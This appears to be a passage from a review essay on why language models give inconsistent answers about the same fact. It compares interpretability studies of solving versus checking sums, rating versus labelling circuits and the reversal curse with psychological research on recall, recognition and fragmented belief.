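A model got credit only if it rejected the faulty solution and accepted a correct one, so random guessing would score about 25%. With a repeated error, three of the four models scored lower. Poor arithmetic can't explain this, because all four models got every sum right when they completed it themselves.

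The circuits for detecting errors suggest a reason. They include attention heads in the lower and middle layers that compare the digits of the sum with the digits of the final answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues call them consistency heads. One of them, in layer 12 of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, responds strongly to a pair of digits when they match and weakly when they don't.

- "5 + 8 = 13. So Jane has 16 apples." The numbers differ, so the model can detect the error.
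- "5 + 8 = 16. So Jane has 13 apples." The numbers differ here too.
- "5 + 8 = 16. So Jane has 16 apples." The numbers match, and the model tends to call the solution valid.

A model can catch any error that appears only once by comparing the two numbers, without working out 5 + 8. The high scores in the first two columns of the table are therefore poor evidence that the models check arithmetic.

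To test whether these heads affect the verdict, the researchers gave each model a solution with a repeated error. They replaced the attention patterns of two to six consistency heads with patterns from a solution in which the error appeared only once, multiplied by 3.1 to 3.4. Detection improved considerably in all four models. This shows that a few heads can control the verdict when amplified, but the test doesn't measure how much they contribute at their normal strength.

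### A result that arrives too late

Bertolazzi and colleagues also traced the circuits that solve the sums and found them mostly in the higher layers. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a probe trained on the model's activations could read the correct result only in those layers.

The order matters because each layer can use only what the layers below it have produced. A result that first appears in layer 22 can't reach a comparison in layer 12 during the same pass through the network. If the model writes the result down, the digits enter at the first layer as new text, and the comparison can then use them. This may be one reason Alpaca-30B became more consistent at arithmetic when it wrote out its reasoning first.

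The researchers tested this explanation by giving the lower layers the result early. Qwen processes "16" as two tokens, "1" and "6". After "5 + 8 = 1", its upper layers should be predicting the next digit, 3. The researchers took the internal numbers from layer 22 at that point and added them to layer 1 at the position of the written "6".

The paper reports that this change improved Qwen 2.5 1.5B's accuracy at detecting repeated errors by around 81%, presumably in percentage points, from 12%. Its accuracy on errors in the sum alone did not fall much. The model could already work out the right digit and compare digits, but it worked out the right digit too late to use it in the comparison.

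The same repair worked well in Qwen 2.5 Math and Phi-3 Mini but helped Llama much less. The probe could partly read the correct sum in the middle layers of both Phi-3 Mini, the best model at detecting repeated errors, and Qwen 2.5 Math, the worst. Having the sum early is apparently not enough to detect errors if the circuit that checks the solution doesn't use it.

This mechanism makes models accept wrong sums, but ChatGPT made the opposite error when it called "7+8=15" false. That prompt also gives the result only once, so the model has no second number to compare it with. The study covers only sums of two one-digit numbers, which the models had to judge immediately. Its evidence that solving and checking are separate comes mainly from the layers in which the two circuits lie, not from a count of the connections they share.

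### Ratings and yes/no verdicts

Feldhus and colleagues compared two ways of giving a judgement. In their example, Gemma 3 12B reads two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. It rates their similarity as 3 out of 5 but answers "No" when asked whether they are similar.

These replies can be consistent. If the model answers "yes" only when it judges the similarity to be above 3, the same internal judgement would produce both. The study examines whether such a shared judgement exists.

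The researchers tested five models on five kinds of judgement: whether a sentence is grammatical, whether one sentence follows from another, how similar two sentences are, how positive a review is and how helpful a chatbot's reply is. Each model judged the same texts with a rating from 1 to 5 and with a label such as "yes" or "no". To trace the rating circuits, they used the model's expected rating, which is the average of the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities. For example, a model that gives 3 a probability of 60% and 4 a probability of 40% has an expected rating of 3.4.

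In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, 200 or fewer connections reproduced nearly all the difference in rating between a good example and a bad one. Feldhus and colleagues call the components found in both the rating circuit and the label circuit the "latent evaluator", which they think computes the judgement. They call the components found in only one circuit "task formatters", which turn the judgement into a number or a word.

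Of the 17 attention heads analysed for grammar in Gemma 3 12B, three belong to the evaluator, nine only to the rating circuit and five only to the yes/no circuit.

The researchers describe a shared judgement that splits into separate formats near the end of the network. When they translated the model's internal numbers into words, the tasks had much in common from about halfway to 85% of the way through the network. At the last layer, the rating prompts produced words for numbers, and the label prompts produced words such as "true" and "false".

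The attention heads fit this description less well. In the grammar example, the three shared heads are in layers 45 to 47, at the top of the network, while heads that belong to only one circuit appear as early as layer 6. Some early heads process only the sentence, which comes before the request for a rating or a yes/no answer. Their activity should therefore be the same in both formats, even though its estimated effect on the reply differs.

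### Switching off the evaluator

A component that appears in both circuits might do something that every task needs, such as reading the text. Feldhus and colleagues therefore switched off the evaluator and tested the models' general knowledge. The table shows rounded percentages for three of these tests. Each cell gives normal accuracy, then accuracy with the evaluator switched off and, in brackets, accuracy with the same number of randomly chosen components switched off instead.

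| | Multiple-choice questions on clinical knowledge | True/false claims | Completing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78 → 48 (20) | 82 → 84 (48) | 45 → 5 (3) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76 → 47 (22) | 79 → 48 (49) | 63 → 6 (12) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 79 → 18 (56) | 81 → 80 (77) | 60 → 50 (63) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 88 → 85 (63) | 87 → 81 (75) | 62 → 54 (54) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79 → 82 (80) | 83 → 83 (81) | 59 → 46 (62) |

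On the multiple-choice and true/false tests, removing the evaluator usually did no more harm than removing random components, and often much less. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that the evaluator is a specialised part of every model except Gemma 3 12B.

But doing less harm than a random ablation is only weak evidence that the evaluator is specialised. Without its evaluator, Qwen 2.5 7B lost 30 points on clinical knowledge and almost all its ability to complete facts. The random sets could also include early layers, which may matter for every task, and that would make the evaluator look more specialised than it is.

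The judgements did collapse when the researchers disabled the evaluator's connections one after another. But they did this by replacing each connection's value with one from an example with the opposite answer, which pushes the model towards the wrong judgement. Setting an output to zero only removes information, so the damage to judgement and the damage to knowledge aren't directly comparable.

Gemma 3 12B is the exception because it scored 18% on clinical knowledge with its evaluator removed, compared with 56% when randomly chosen components were removed instead. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model could no longer do the task.

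Part of the damage came from the three shared attention heads. Switching off only those heads reduced the clinical score from 79% to 63%, while switching off three random heads had no effect. Switching off the shared heads barely changed how well the model completed facts (60.3% before, 60.0% after). In this model, the three heads seem to help with choosing between options but not with recalling a fact. The rest of the evaluator does affect recall, in both Gemma 3 12B and the 27B model.

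Feldhus and colleagues also traced circuits for judging whether factual claims are true, which resembles a validator query. Depending on the settings, these circuits contained 71–92% of the evaluator's components in Gemma 3 12B and 36–64% in Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Judging a sentence's grammar and checking a fact seem to share components. But switching off a smaller core of the evaluator hardly changed either model's accuracy on true/false claims, so a component can belong to a circuit without being essential to the task.

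### Moving a judgement between formats

If both formats use the same judgement, a judgement formed for a rating should also work in a yes/no answer. To test this, the researchers saved the evaluator's activity while a model rated a good example, then inserted it while the same model judged a bad example with a yes/no verdict or a similar label. The table shows how often the reply changed to the positive label. A † indicates 26 or fewer examples.

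| | Grammar | Does it follow? | Similarity | Review | Chatbot reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100%† | 99% | 100% | 66% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25%† | 4% | – | 0% | 22%† |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15% | 4% | 50% | 0% | 8%† |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 92%† | 4% | 5% | 31% | 41% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 1% | 97% | 1% | 5%† |

Qwen 2.5 7B clearly shows the expected effect. It changed almost all its verdicts on four of the five tasks and never replied "5", so the transfer carried over the judgement but not the rating format. However, fewer than half of the verdicts changed in 16 of the 24 combinations tested.

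Feldhus and colleagues attribute most of these failures to the formatters. In the task on whether one sentence follows from another, the model chooses among three labels, and they argue that the inserted judgement spreads across competing labels, so none stands out. But the transfer also failed on many yes/no tasks. They acknowledge that the evaluator's activity may instead be specific to a format itself in those models.

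In another experiment, they took the average difference in the evaluator's activity between good and bad examples and added it to the model's activity on a new text. A difference taken from grammar ratings also raised ratings on another task. In Gemma 3 27B, for example, the average rating for whether one sentence follows from another rose from 3.36 to 4.94. The difference taken from yes/no verdicts on similarity did not reliably raise similarity ratings, which stayed at an average of 3.7 in the same model. The researchers take this failure as a sign that the formatters interfere, but it would also happen if ratings and yes/no verdicts used different internal representations.

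Transfers from a label to a rating also rarely worked. The expected rating rose for most examples in 17 of 24 combinations, but the model's most likely rating seldom reached 4 or 5. Even in Qwen 2.5 7B, inserting a positive verdict on grammar lowered the expected rating from 2.29 to 1.65. The evidence that one judgement produces both ratings and labels is therefore strong for transfers from ratings to labels in Qwen 2.5 7B, and mixed elsewhere.

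### Short and long answers

Rating or labelling a text requires judgement, but a model can also answer a factual question in more than one form. In the study by Obaid ul Islam and colleagues, the short and long answers were either both right or both wrong for 73–78% of facts, and in most of those cases both were wrong.

For four small Qwen models, the researchers also compared the components behind the two answers. They chose 60 facts per model, half of them right in both forms and half right in only one. They switched off each component in turn and calculated:

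importance = (normal score − score without the component) / normal score

The score is the model's raw output value for a token of the answer. If removing a component lowers the score from 20 to 15, that component's importance is 0.25. The researchers then added components in order of importance until they recovered at least 90% of the normal score. Because answers have several tokens, the researchers matched each token in the short answer with the most similar ones in the long answer.

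| | Right in both forms | Right in one form only |
|---|---|---|
| Shared components, as a share of both sets combined | 31.6% | 27.2% |
| Shared components, as a share of the smaller set | 55.2% | 49.9% |

The two sets of components overlapped slightly more when the model answered both questions correctly, but even then they shared less than a third of their combined components.

A simple statistical model used six measures of similarity to predict whether a fact would be right in both forms or in only one. Its accuracy was 78% according to the paper's abstract and 76% according to the results section, compared with 50% for guessing. The best single measure was whether the attention heads had a similar order of importance for both answers. The 78% is unrelated to the 73–78% agreement between answers, because the prediction test left out every fact that was wrong both times.

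It is also unclear whether different components caused the errors. When one answer is right and the other wrong, the model has usually written different words, and writing different words may require different components even if the model looked up the fact in the same way. The researchers did not test whether making the components more similar would make the answers agree.

A question's position in the prompt may explain some of the errors, even if the model stores the facts in the same way. In long answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first of five requested facts to 30.1% for the fifth. Answers were also more likely to be right after a run of right answers and less likely after a run of wrong ones. An early error may mislead the model later in the same reply, but some topics are also better known than others, since half came from Wikipedia's most viewed pages and half from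 its least viewed.

In principle, a more direct approach is to ablate whatever encodes a fact for one task and see whether the model can still use the fact in another. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (June 2026) does this for pairs of facts and tasks, and reports that the same fact depends on different parameters under different tasks. This held for facts from both pretraining and fine-tuning. The paper concludes that task format determines storage "at least in part", so different tasks may still share some storage.

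### Two directions of one fact

Short and long answers to a question contain the same fact, but reversing the question changes which half of the fact is the answer. Coda-Forno and colleagues examined the internal workings of models that could answer in both directions after training on text with hidden words.

Their main ablation changed the training, not the finished model. Accuracy on reversed questions fell to 0% because training never hid the name those questions ask for. In another test, a model that never had to predict the second name in a fact failed to recall that name even in the original order, although it had seen the name at every training step. These results show that a model has to practise producing each half of a fact, but they don't show where the model stores each half.

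To study storage, the researchers compared activity in the MLP blocks for forward and reverse questions at the point where the model gives its answer, averaging the results over 20 facts. The activity for a fact was far from the activity for its reverse. If the model had one record of a fact for both directions, the two questions might be expected to produce similar activity.

Even if a model represents a fact and its reverse differently, the difference might be similar for every fact. Words show this kind of pattern in some language models, where the difference between the representations of "man" and "king" resembles the difference between those of "woman" and "queen".

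Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted each reversed fact's representation from the original's. They trained a linear probe to tell these differences from the differences between two separate facts. For the model with masked fine-tuning, the probe couldn't distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. For the model with masked language modelling, it mainly confused reversals with pairs of facts about the same first name. They conclude that both models probably store the two directions as separate entries.

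A linear probe can miss a more complicated link, as the paper acknowledges. For example, if reversing a fact shifted its representation one way for half the relations and the opposite way for the rest, a linear probe might find no pattern even though the shifts followed a rule. The distances are also weak evidence, because the model is about to give a different answer in each direction. Its internal state just before writing "Paris" would probably differ from its state just before writing "France", even if both answers came from one record.

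The models had learned which order was true, not just that the two names go together. After learning that "femp are more dangerous than glon", they never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp". Coda-Forno and colleagues accept that, judged by behaviour alone, masked language modelling might count as learning the fact itself.

Theories of simpler models allow the two directions of a fact to use either separate weights or the same ones. In the one-layer left-to-right model that Ma and colleagues analysed, training on one direction leaves the weights for the other at zero. Jeon and colleagues studied a one-layer diffusion model that can use the same stored weight for both. Whether a model needs to store a fact separately for each direction may therefore depend on its design and training.

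### How the four results fit together

| | Tasks compared | Proposed pattern | Did changing internal activity change the answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertolazzi and colleagues | Solving a sum and checking it | Two computations | Yes, but one repair helped Llama only modestly |
| Feldhus and colleagues | Rating a text and labelling it | One judgement with two outlets | Reliably in Qwen 2.5 7B, less often in the others |
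| Obaid ul Islam and colleagues | Short and long answers | Partly shared routes | Not tested |
| Coda-Forno and colleagues | A fact and its reverse | Two records | Not tested |

The studies changed different things, so these patterns don't contradict each other. A rating and a label can both depend on the same judgement of a text, so with a shared component the model wouldn't have to learn the same skill twice. Solving a sum and checking whether two numbers match are different computations. Questions about a fact and its reverse have different answers, and ordinary training teaches the model to produce only one of them.

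None of the four studies directly compares producing a stored fact with checking it, such as naming the capital of France and then confirming that it is Paris. The closest evidence is from Gemma 3 12B, where switching off three attention heads harmed multiple-choice answers but not fact completion. That result is about how the model uses a few heads, and it doesn't show that the model stores any fact twice.

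Low overlap between circuits is also weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than it may seem. Feldhus and colleagues traced the same task in the same model on two halves of their data, and the two circuits shared 22–78% of their connections. When they traced one task with a different method, using ten pairs of examples, the new circuit shared just 2–3% of its connections with the original, though this was still more than chance would produce. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also found that circuits for different variants of one task can have few connections in common. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) cites research in which several different circuits account for the same behaviour. Low overlap could therefore result from the method, the examples, spare pathways in the model or separate mechanisms for the two questions.

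Two questions about one fact can use mostly the same components without retrieving the fact in the same way. A single MLP block can hold many facts, so both questions can depend on the same block but use different entries in it. They can also use different attention heads to reach the same entry. Counting shared components can't distinguish these cases, so experiments that alter one stored fact and then test several kinds of question are more informative.

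## Do people show the same gaps?

People also recognise names they couldn't recall, and change their survey answers when the order of the options changes. Psychologists have measured these effects since the nineteenth century, and their experiments help show which of the models' failures are unusual. West and colleagues gave people and models the same tasks, but most of the human evidence comes from research on memory and survey responses.

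### Recall and recognition

In a recall test, a person produces an answer from memory, as a model does after a generator query. In a recognition test, the person sees a candidate and judges it, as a model does after a validator query. But people in memory experiments usually judge whether a word was on a list they studied, whereas a model given a validator query judges whether an answer is correct.

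Recognition is usually easier than recall. *When is recall higher than recognition?* (Tulving, 1968) gives two reasons: recognition involves fewer alternatives and requires the person to remember less. Someone who remembers only that a colleague's name starts with K can't produce the name but may be able to pick it from a list of five. Fewer alternatives also make guessing easier, which could account for most of the models' apparent advantage at checking facts.

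Psychologists disagree about whether recognition depends on one process or two. A woman may recognise a man at a bus stop because she remembers meeting him at a wedding (recollection) or because his face just seems familiar (familiarity). *The Nature of Recollection and Familiarity* (Yonelinas, 2002) reviews 30 years of research on theories that treat these as separate processes. In one-process theories, recollection differs from familiarity only in that the memory is stronger.

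Yonelinas, Ramey and Riddell (2022), in *Recognition Memory*, defend the two-process account. When people have very little time to answer, their judgments of which of two lists a word was on suffer more than their judgments of whether they saw it at all. Over short delays, memory for the word itself fades faster than memory for which list it was on. A single measure of memory strength can't easily explain both results. However, in three experiments designed to separate the two processes as far as possible, Pratte and Rouder (2012) found that a single process explained the results better. If decades of experiments on people have not settled this question, a model's answers alone are unlikely to show whether it produces and checks facts by separate mechanisms.

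Memory researchers also have to allow for a bias towards "yes". In an example from Yonelinas and colleagues, one group calls 78% of the pictures they studied "old", along with 35% of new ones. Another group calls 60% of studied pictures and 10% of new ones "old". The first group may remember more, or may just be readier to say "old". Subtracting the rate for new pictures from the rate for studied ones gives 43 points for the first group and 50 for the second, but even this difference can depend on how readily each group says "old".

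Yonelinas and colleagues recommend asking people how confident they are and calculating both rates at each level of confidence. The results form a curve, and if both groups fall on the same one, their memory is equally good. GPT 5.4's acceptance rates of 82% for right answers and 36% for wrong ones give one point on such a curve. A researcher with access to the model's log-odds could plot the rest of the curve.

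### Recalling a word but failing to recognise it

People can also produce a word and then fail to recognise it. Tulving had 16 students learn 48 pairs such as "tooth–ache" and "air–port" until they could recall the second word of every pair from the first, twice in a row. They then ticked the words they had learned on an alphabetical list that mixed the 48 second words with the second words of 48 pairs they hadn't studied. Although they had unlimited time, on average they found only 43.4 of the 48 words they had just recalled perfectly, and wrongly ticked fewer than one new word each.

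Tulving attributes this to a helpful cue that was present in the recall test but missing from the recognition test. "Tooth" led the students to "ache", but "ache" appeared alone on the recognition test. He argues that recall can't be better than recognition when the cues are identical.

Tulving and Thomson produced a larger effect in 1973. *Encoding specificity revisited* (2012) describes their experiment, which had four steps:

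1. People studied pairs of weakly related words, such as "whisky–WATER", and tried to remember the word in capitals.
2. They saw a new cue, such as "lake", and wrote down six words that it brought to mind. These often included "water".
3. They circled any words they had written that were also among the capitalised words from step 1.
4. They saw the original cue, "whisky", and tried to recall the word that went with it.

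People recalled 63% of the words in step 4 but recognised only 24% of those they had written in step 2. The two percentages cover different sets of words, but the gap is large. A likely explanation is that "whisky" brings to mind water as a drink, while "lake" brings to mind water for swimming. *Encoding specificity revisited* tested this idea on 60 people and found only partial support. Recognition was 46% and 53% when the old and new cues had the same kind of relation to the word, and 32% and 46% when they had different kinds.

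These experiments test memory for a recent list, but the effect also occurs in general knowledge, which is closer to what a model learns in training. Muter (1978) asked 54 people to identify famous surnames, then tested whether they could recall the same names from clues. They had failed to recognise 53.4% of the names they later recalled. In an example from a later study, people could fail to recognise "Cooper" in a list but then complete the clue "author of *The Last of the Mohicans*: James Fenimore ____".

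That study, Muter's *Recognition and Recall of Words with a Single Meaning* (1984), tested 24 students on common surnames such as Cooper and compared the results with those for rare ones such as Kierkegaard.

| | Common surnames | Rare surnames |
|---|---|---|
| Famous names recognised | 45.8% | 47.4% |
| Recalled names that people had failed to recognise | 35% | 1.4% |
| Other names wrongly called famous | 14.9% | 5.4% |

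Muter favoured a theory in which all knowledge belongs to one network and a common name has several entries in it. "Cooper" might make someone think of a neighbour, while "Kierkegaard" can lead only to the philosopher. He also showed that the same pattern of errors could fit a quite different theory, in which memory consists only of traces of individual experiences.

### Rejecting an answer just given

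In most of these studies, some time passed between the two tests. Ozubko, Sirianni and colleagues (2021), in *Recallable but not recognizable*, had people judge each word immediately after typing it, which is closer to how researchers test models. Students studied 24 words and then completed 48 trials. On each trial they typed a word, from the list if possible, and then marked it as "old" (studied) or "new". One group saw a cue on each trial, such as "left" for the studied word "right", and the other group saw none.

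When they had cues, the students marked as "new" 22% of the studied words they had typed, compared with 7% without cues. Both rates are higher than the 2% of right answers that Gemma 3 27B rejected in the trivia test by Kumaran and colleagues, but the students were not rejecting a fact. Even people who haven't studied the list respond to cues like these with the target word 58% of the time on average. A student who had forgotten seeing "right" could still type it in response to "left" and then honestly report not remembering it. Brain recordings support this explanation, because they lacked the signs of recollection for words the students failed to recognise.

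The cue also disappeared before the students made their judgement. A validator query such as "7+8=15, true or false?" keeps the sum in view, so by Tulving's reasoning someone who can get from 7+8 to 15 should also recognise 15 as the answer. However, a true/false prompt contains words that the original question doesn't, and these might act as different cues for a model. But none of these experiments found people denying a simple sum they had just done and could still see.

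### Remembering pairs backwards

The human counterpart of the reversal curse would be learning a pair of words in one order and failing to recall it in the other. Early theorists expected something like this because they thought studying A and then B creates a link from A to B and a separate, weaker link from B to A. In 1962, Asch and Ebenholtz proposed instead that people store the pair as a single unit, which either word can bring back.

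They thought some studies had found better recall in the forward direction because people had more practice at producing the second word. As Kahana recounts in *Associative symmetry and memory theory*, people in those studies practised saying the second word whenever they saw the first. Left-to-right training gives models the same one-sided practice.

Kahana tested 15 students on lists of 12 noun pairs. The students read each pair aloud from left to right, then were given one word of a pair and had to recall the other. The table shows how often they succeeded on the first test.

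| Times the pair appeared | Second word from first | First word from second |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 32.9% | 33.6% |
| Three times | 64.8% | 64.4% |
| Five times | 73.2% | 71.8% |

Equal averages don't show that people store each pair as a unit. Someone could remember half the pairs only forwards and the other half only backwards, and would get the same score in both directions. Kahana therefore tested every pair twice, sometimes in the same direction and sometimes in opposite directions. He measured how well the first result predicted the second:

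*Q* = (*ad* − *bc*) / (*ad* + *bc*)

Here *a* is the number of pairs recalled on both tests, *b* the number recalled only on the first, *c* the number recalled only on the second, and *d* the number recalled on neither. If a student recalled 40 pairs on both tests, 3 only on the first, 4 only on the second and 25 on neither, *Q* would be (1,000 − 12) / (1,000 + 12) = 0.98. A value of 0 would mean that the first result did not help predict the second.

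The average was 0.88 for tests in the same direction and 0.91 for tests in opposite directions. Differences in attention could raise both figures, since students would do better in either direction on pairs they had noticed. But if the two directions depended on separate links, the second figure should have been lower than the first.

A simple mathematical model makes the contrast with language models clearer. Suppose that lists of numbers **a** and **b** represent the two words, each with length 1 and no overlap between them. A memory for the pair can be written as:

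**W** = *f* **ba**ᵀ + *r* **ab**ᵀ

When cued with **a**, this memory returns *f***b**, and when cued with **b**, it returns *r***a**, so *f* and *r* are the strengths of forward and backward recall. If *r* is zero, the memory can recall only forwards, which is what ordinary training produces in the one-layer left-to-right models described earlier. In people, the two strengths seem to rise and fall together. Rizzuto and Kahana, in *An Autoassociative Neural Network Model of Paired-Associate Learning*, found that their network fitted human results significantly better when the strengths were highly correlated.

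The students had advantages that GPT-3 lacked when it learned about Daphne Barrington. They saw both words on the screen at once and knew they could be tested in either direction. They also took the test within minutes of studying, so their task may be more like reversing a fact given in the prompt, which GPT-3 could do almost perfectly.

People do have trouble with direction in longer sequences. Most people find the alphabet much harder to recite backwards, for example. In *Associative asymmetry in probed recall of serial lists*, Kahana and Caplan (2002) found that people recalled lists, and even groups of three words, better in the forward direction. When people can recall a list in any order, they are about twice as likely to follow a word with the one after it on the list as with the one before it.

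Practicing a word pair in one direction can also leave recall slower in the other. In a 1970 experiment by Waugh that Kahana describes, people got faster at giving the second word over repeated trials, but slowed almost to their original speed when they had to give the first word instead. This is a milder form of the reversal curse, since people still recall the answer but take longer to do it.

### Survey answers

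Survey designers have long known that the form of a question affects the answer. The answer to an open question depends on what comes to mind, while a closed question can suggest answers the person would not have thought of. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models respond as people do to five changes in closed questions.

| Change to the question | How people tend to respond |
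|---|---|
| Ask whether they agree with a statement | They agree more often |
| Replace "not allow" with "forbid" | They answer differently, although the result would be the same |
| Reverse the order of the options | They favour options near the top of a written list |
| Add "don't know" to a scale with a middle option | Those without an opinion split between the two |
| Remove the middle option | They move to mild agreement or disagreement |

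The researchers made 2,578 pairs of original and altered questions, based on Pew Research Center surveys, and asked each of nine Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 models every question 50 times. They also added typing errors, such as "sicence" for "science", which earlier research had found don't affect people's answers.

No model matched the human pattern for all five changes, and typing errors significantly changed the answers of every model. People are less easily swayed when they feel sure of their opinion, but the models did not show this pattern. Models trained on human feedback, a common step in making chatbots, generally reacted less than the basic versions to the five changes but more to typing errors.

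Tjuatja and colleagues didn't ask people the altered questions. They relied on published findings about similar questions, so some differences between models and people could come from the questions themselves. The questions were also all multiple choice, so the study doesn't show whether models' and people's answers change in the same way between open and closed questions.

Other studies found that people and models respond differently to the options. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that models favoured the option labelled "A" even when it wasn't at the top of the list. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the order of the options moved the models' average answer towards options later in the list by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 of a point on a five-point scale. The paper notes that order effects in human surveys are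 generally modest.

Not all models share the human tendency to agree. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites a study by Braun in which models leaned towards "No" in English. In its own tests, some models strongly favoured "yes" and others "no". A survey designer therefore can't rely on a model to predict how people will react to a new wording, even if its answers to the original question resemble theirs.

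### What the comparison excuses

The human results are a good reason not to treat one failed question as proof of ignorance. Someone who fails to pick "Cooper" from a list may still know who wrote *The Last of the Mohicans*, and the same can be true of a model. People also show a difference between producing and recognising an answer, so models are not unusual in having one.

The comparison helps less in explaining a direct contradiction. A person who wrote that 7+8 is 15 and then marked "7+8=15" as false would usually notice the conflict on seeing both answers together, and correct one. A person answering a second question normally remembers the first, so a fair comparison would show the model both answers in one context.

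A model's mistakes would be no less harmful if people made very similar ones. When a hospital uses a model to check prescriptions, the important measures are how many errors the model misses and how many correct prescriptions it rejects. People make these errors too, but a human checker and a model may catch some of each other's mistakes if they fail for different reasons.

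## Does the model hold separate stores of knowledge, or one store it reads unevenly?

Muter found that one pattern of human memory errors could fit both a theory of knowledge as a single network and a theory of knowledge as a collection of separate traces. Similarly, several internal arrangements could produce a language model's conflicting answers. But with a model, unlike a person, researchers can change one fact in the weights and see which answers change with it.

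### Four explanations

- **Separate stores.** The model encodes a fact more than once, and each kind of question reaches only its own copy.
- **Shallow retrieval.** The model encodes the fact once, but only some wordings or formats supply a cue that reaches it.
- **No standing belief.** The weights hold many loose associations, and the model assembles an answer from them for each prompt. Between prompts, nothing in the model counts as its view of the fact.
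- **Reading artefact.** The model treats the fact consistently, and the conflict comes from how researchers read its answers.

| | Shared components | Training in one format | Forgetting | Fact placed in the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate stores** | Different components hold the fact for different questions | Teaches the fact for that format only | One answer can vanish while another survives | Repairs all formats |
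| **Shallow retrieval** | One component holds the fact, and different ones lead to it | Practising a format on some facts opens it for others | Weak cues fail first | Repairs all formats, and a cue that doesn't state the fact may be enough |
| **No standing belief** | Overlap varies from prompt to prompt | Spreads unevenly, with no single pattern | Answers fade piecemeal | Works if the text outweighs the model's associations |
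| **Reading artefact** | Same components until the answer is read | Reaches every format | All formats fade together | Leaves the conflict in place |

Some of these tests do little to distinguish between the explanations. The first three explanations all predict that putting a fact in the context will help, since the model can then copy it from the text. Tests of forgetting are only slightly more useful. Davidson and colleagues found that models lose the ability to produce a fact sooner than the ability to verify it, which makes a pure artefact unlikely. But the model could have two copies of the fact that fade at different speeds, or one copy that it loses access to through a weak cue sooner than through a strong one.

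The two possibilities differ most clearly in the effect training should have. Practising a format on other facts can't create a missing copy of a fact if the model stores a separate copy for each format, but it should help the model retrieve the fact if the format is only a way of reaching a single store.

The third explanation is the hardest to refute because it predicts the least. It also depends on what counts as a belief, a question philosophers debated about people long before language models existed.

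### One mind, several answers

A telephone directory sorted by name and one sorted by number can contain the same listings. Elga and Rayo (2019) point out in *Fragmentation and information access* that early computer hackers prized directories sorted by number because they could immediately find the name behind a number. With an ordinary directory, they would have had to read hundreds of pages.

Memory can work the same way. In one of Elga and Rayo's examples, Jack has a neighbour, Beatrice Ogden, in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she is the person in 23-H, but when asked who lives in 23-H, he can't produce her name. If we say that Jack believes Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, we wrongly predict that he can answer both questions, and if we say that he doesn't, we wrongly predict that he can answer neither. Elga and Rayo conclude that a description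 of someone's mind has to specify which information is available for which purpose.

They build on the idea that one mind can be divided into several belief states, which they credit to David Lewis (1982) and Robert Stalnaker (1984). Stalnaker used this "fragmentation" to help explain why people don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Andy Egan suggested in 2008 that creatures like us may need it, because our senses give us beliefs immediately but are not perfectly reliable. A mistake presumably does less damage if it stays in one belief state.

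Elga and Rayo set out such a mind in an access table. Each row pairs a situation, which they call an elicitation condition, with the information available in it. The same can be done for a model. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, altered a model's weights to make it say that Hoagy Carmichael wrote the song "Tainted Love", which Ed Cobb wrote. This is the access table of the edited model, apparently Llama 3 8B, for that one fact:

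| Elicitation condition | Information available |
|---|---|
| Asked what Hoagy Carmichael wrote | Hoagy Carmichael wrote "Tainted Love" |
| Asked who wrote "Tainted Love" | Ed Cobb wrote "Tainted Love" |

The first row is false, but Elga and Rayo count false claims as information too. The second row would be blank in Jack's table, whereas the model has a conflicting answer there.

An access table can't show which of the four explanations is right, and Elga and Rayo don't intend it to. They say the rows need not match any parts of the mind, and the information need not be stored in advance. Two stores, one store with two cues, or a system that stores nothing and produces each answer on demand could all result in the same table. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* makes a related distinction between divided belief states and a rival account, which attributes the limits to how a mind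 processes its representations.

A table with one row for every possible prompt would list a model's behaviour without explaining it. Elga and Rayo look for conditions narrow enough to predict what the subject will do but broad enough to reveal a pattern.

### When is there no belief left?

Elga and Rayo assign the edited model a definite state in each row. Eric Schwitzgebel's account of in-between belief allows us to say instead that the model is somewhere between believing and not believing that Carmichael wrote the song. Elga and Rayo regard his work as congenial to theirs. The two approaches can agree about everything the model will say while differing on whether to describe the model as having two whole beliefs or one partial one.

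Interpretationists think that having a belief means behaving in ways that make sense if one has it, which limits how inconsistent a believer can be. Wilder argues in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that any behaviour would fit some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs and preferences, so attributing beliefs is useful only if we measure them against what a rational agent ought to believe. People fall short of that standard too. On this view, a model that contradicts itself once about 7+8 may have made a mistake, but if its answer changed with every rewording, there would be no belief to attribute.

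Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that a representation inside a language model should meet to count as a belief: it should track the truth (accuracy), respect the logical relations between claims (coherence), work the same way across subjects (uniformity) and affect what the model does (use). They argue that no single condition is enough. In the arithmetic study by Bertolazzi and colleagues, for example, Qwen 2.5 Math seemed to hold the correct sum without using it to check the solution.

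Inconsistent answers count most against the model's coherence, but the idea of fragmentation suggests a reply. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, represent one state of mind with a family of probability functions, each tied to a different choice, and require coherence only locally. By that standard, the edited Llama could be coherent when asked about Carmichael and coherent when asked about the song, even though its two answers conflict. But if we may add a compartment whenever two answers clash, every set of answers counts as coherent, which is Wilder's problem again. Adding compartments is useful only if it helps us predict something, such as which other answers will change when a fact is changed.

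### Learning a format before learning the fact

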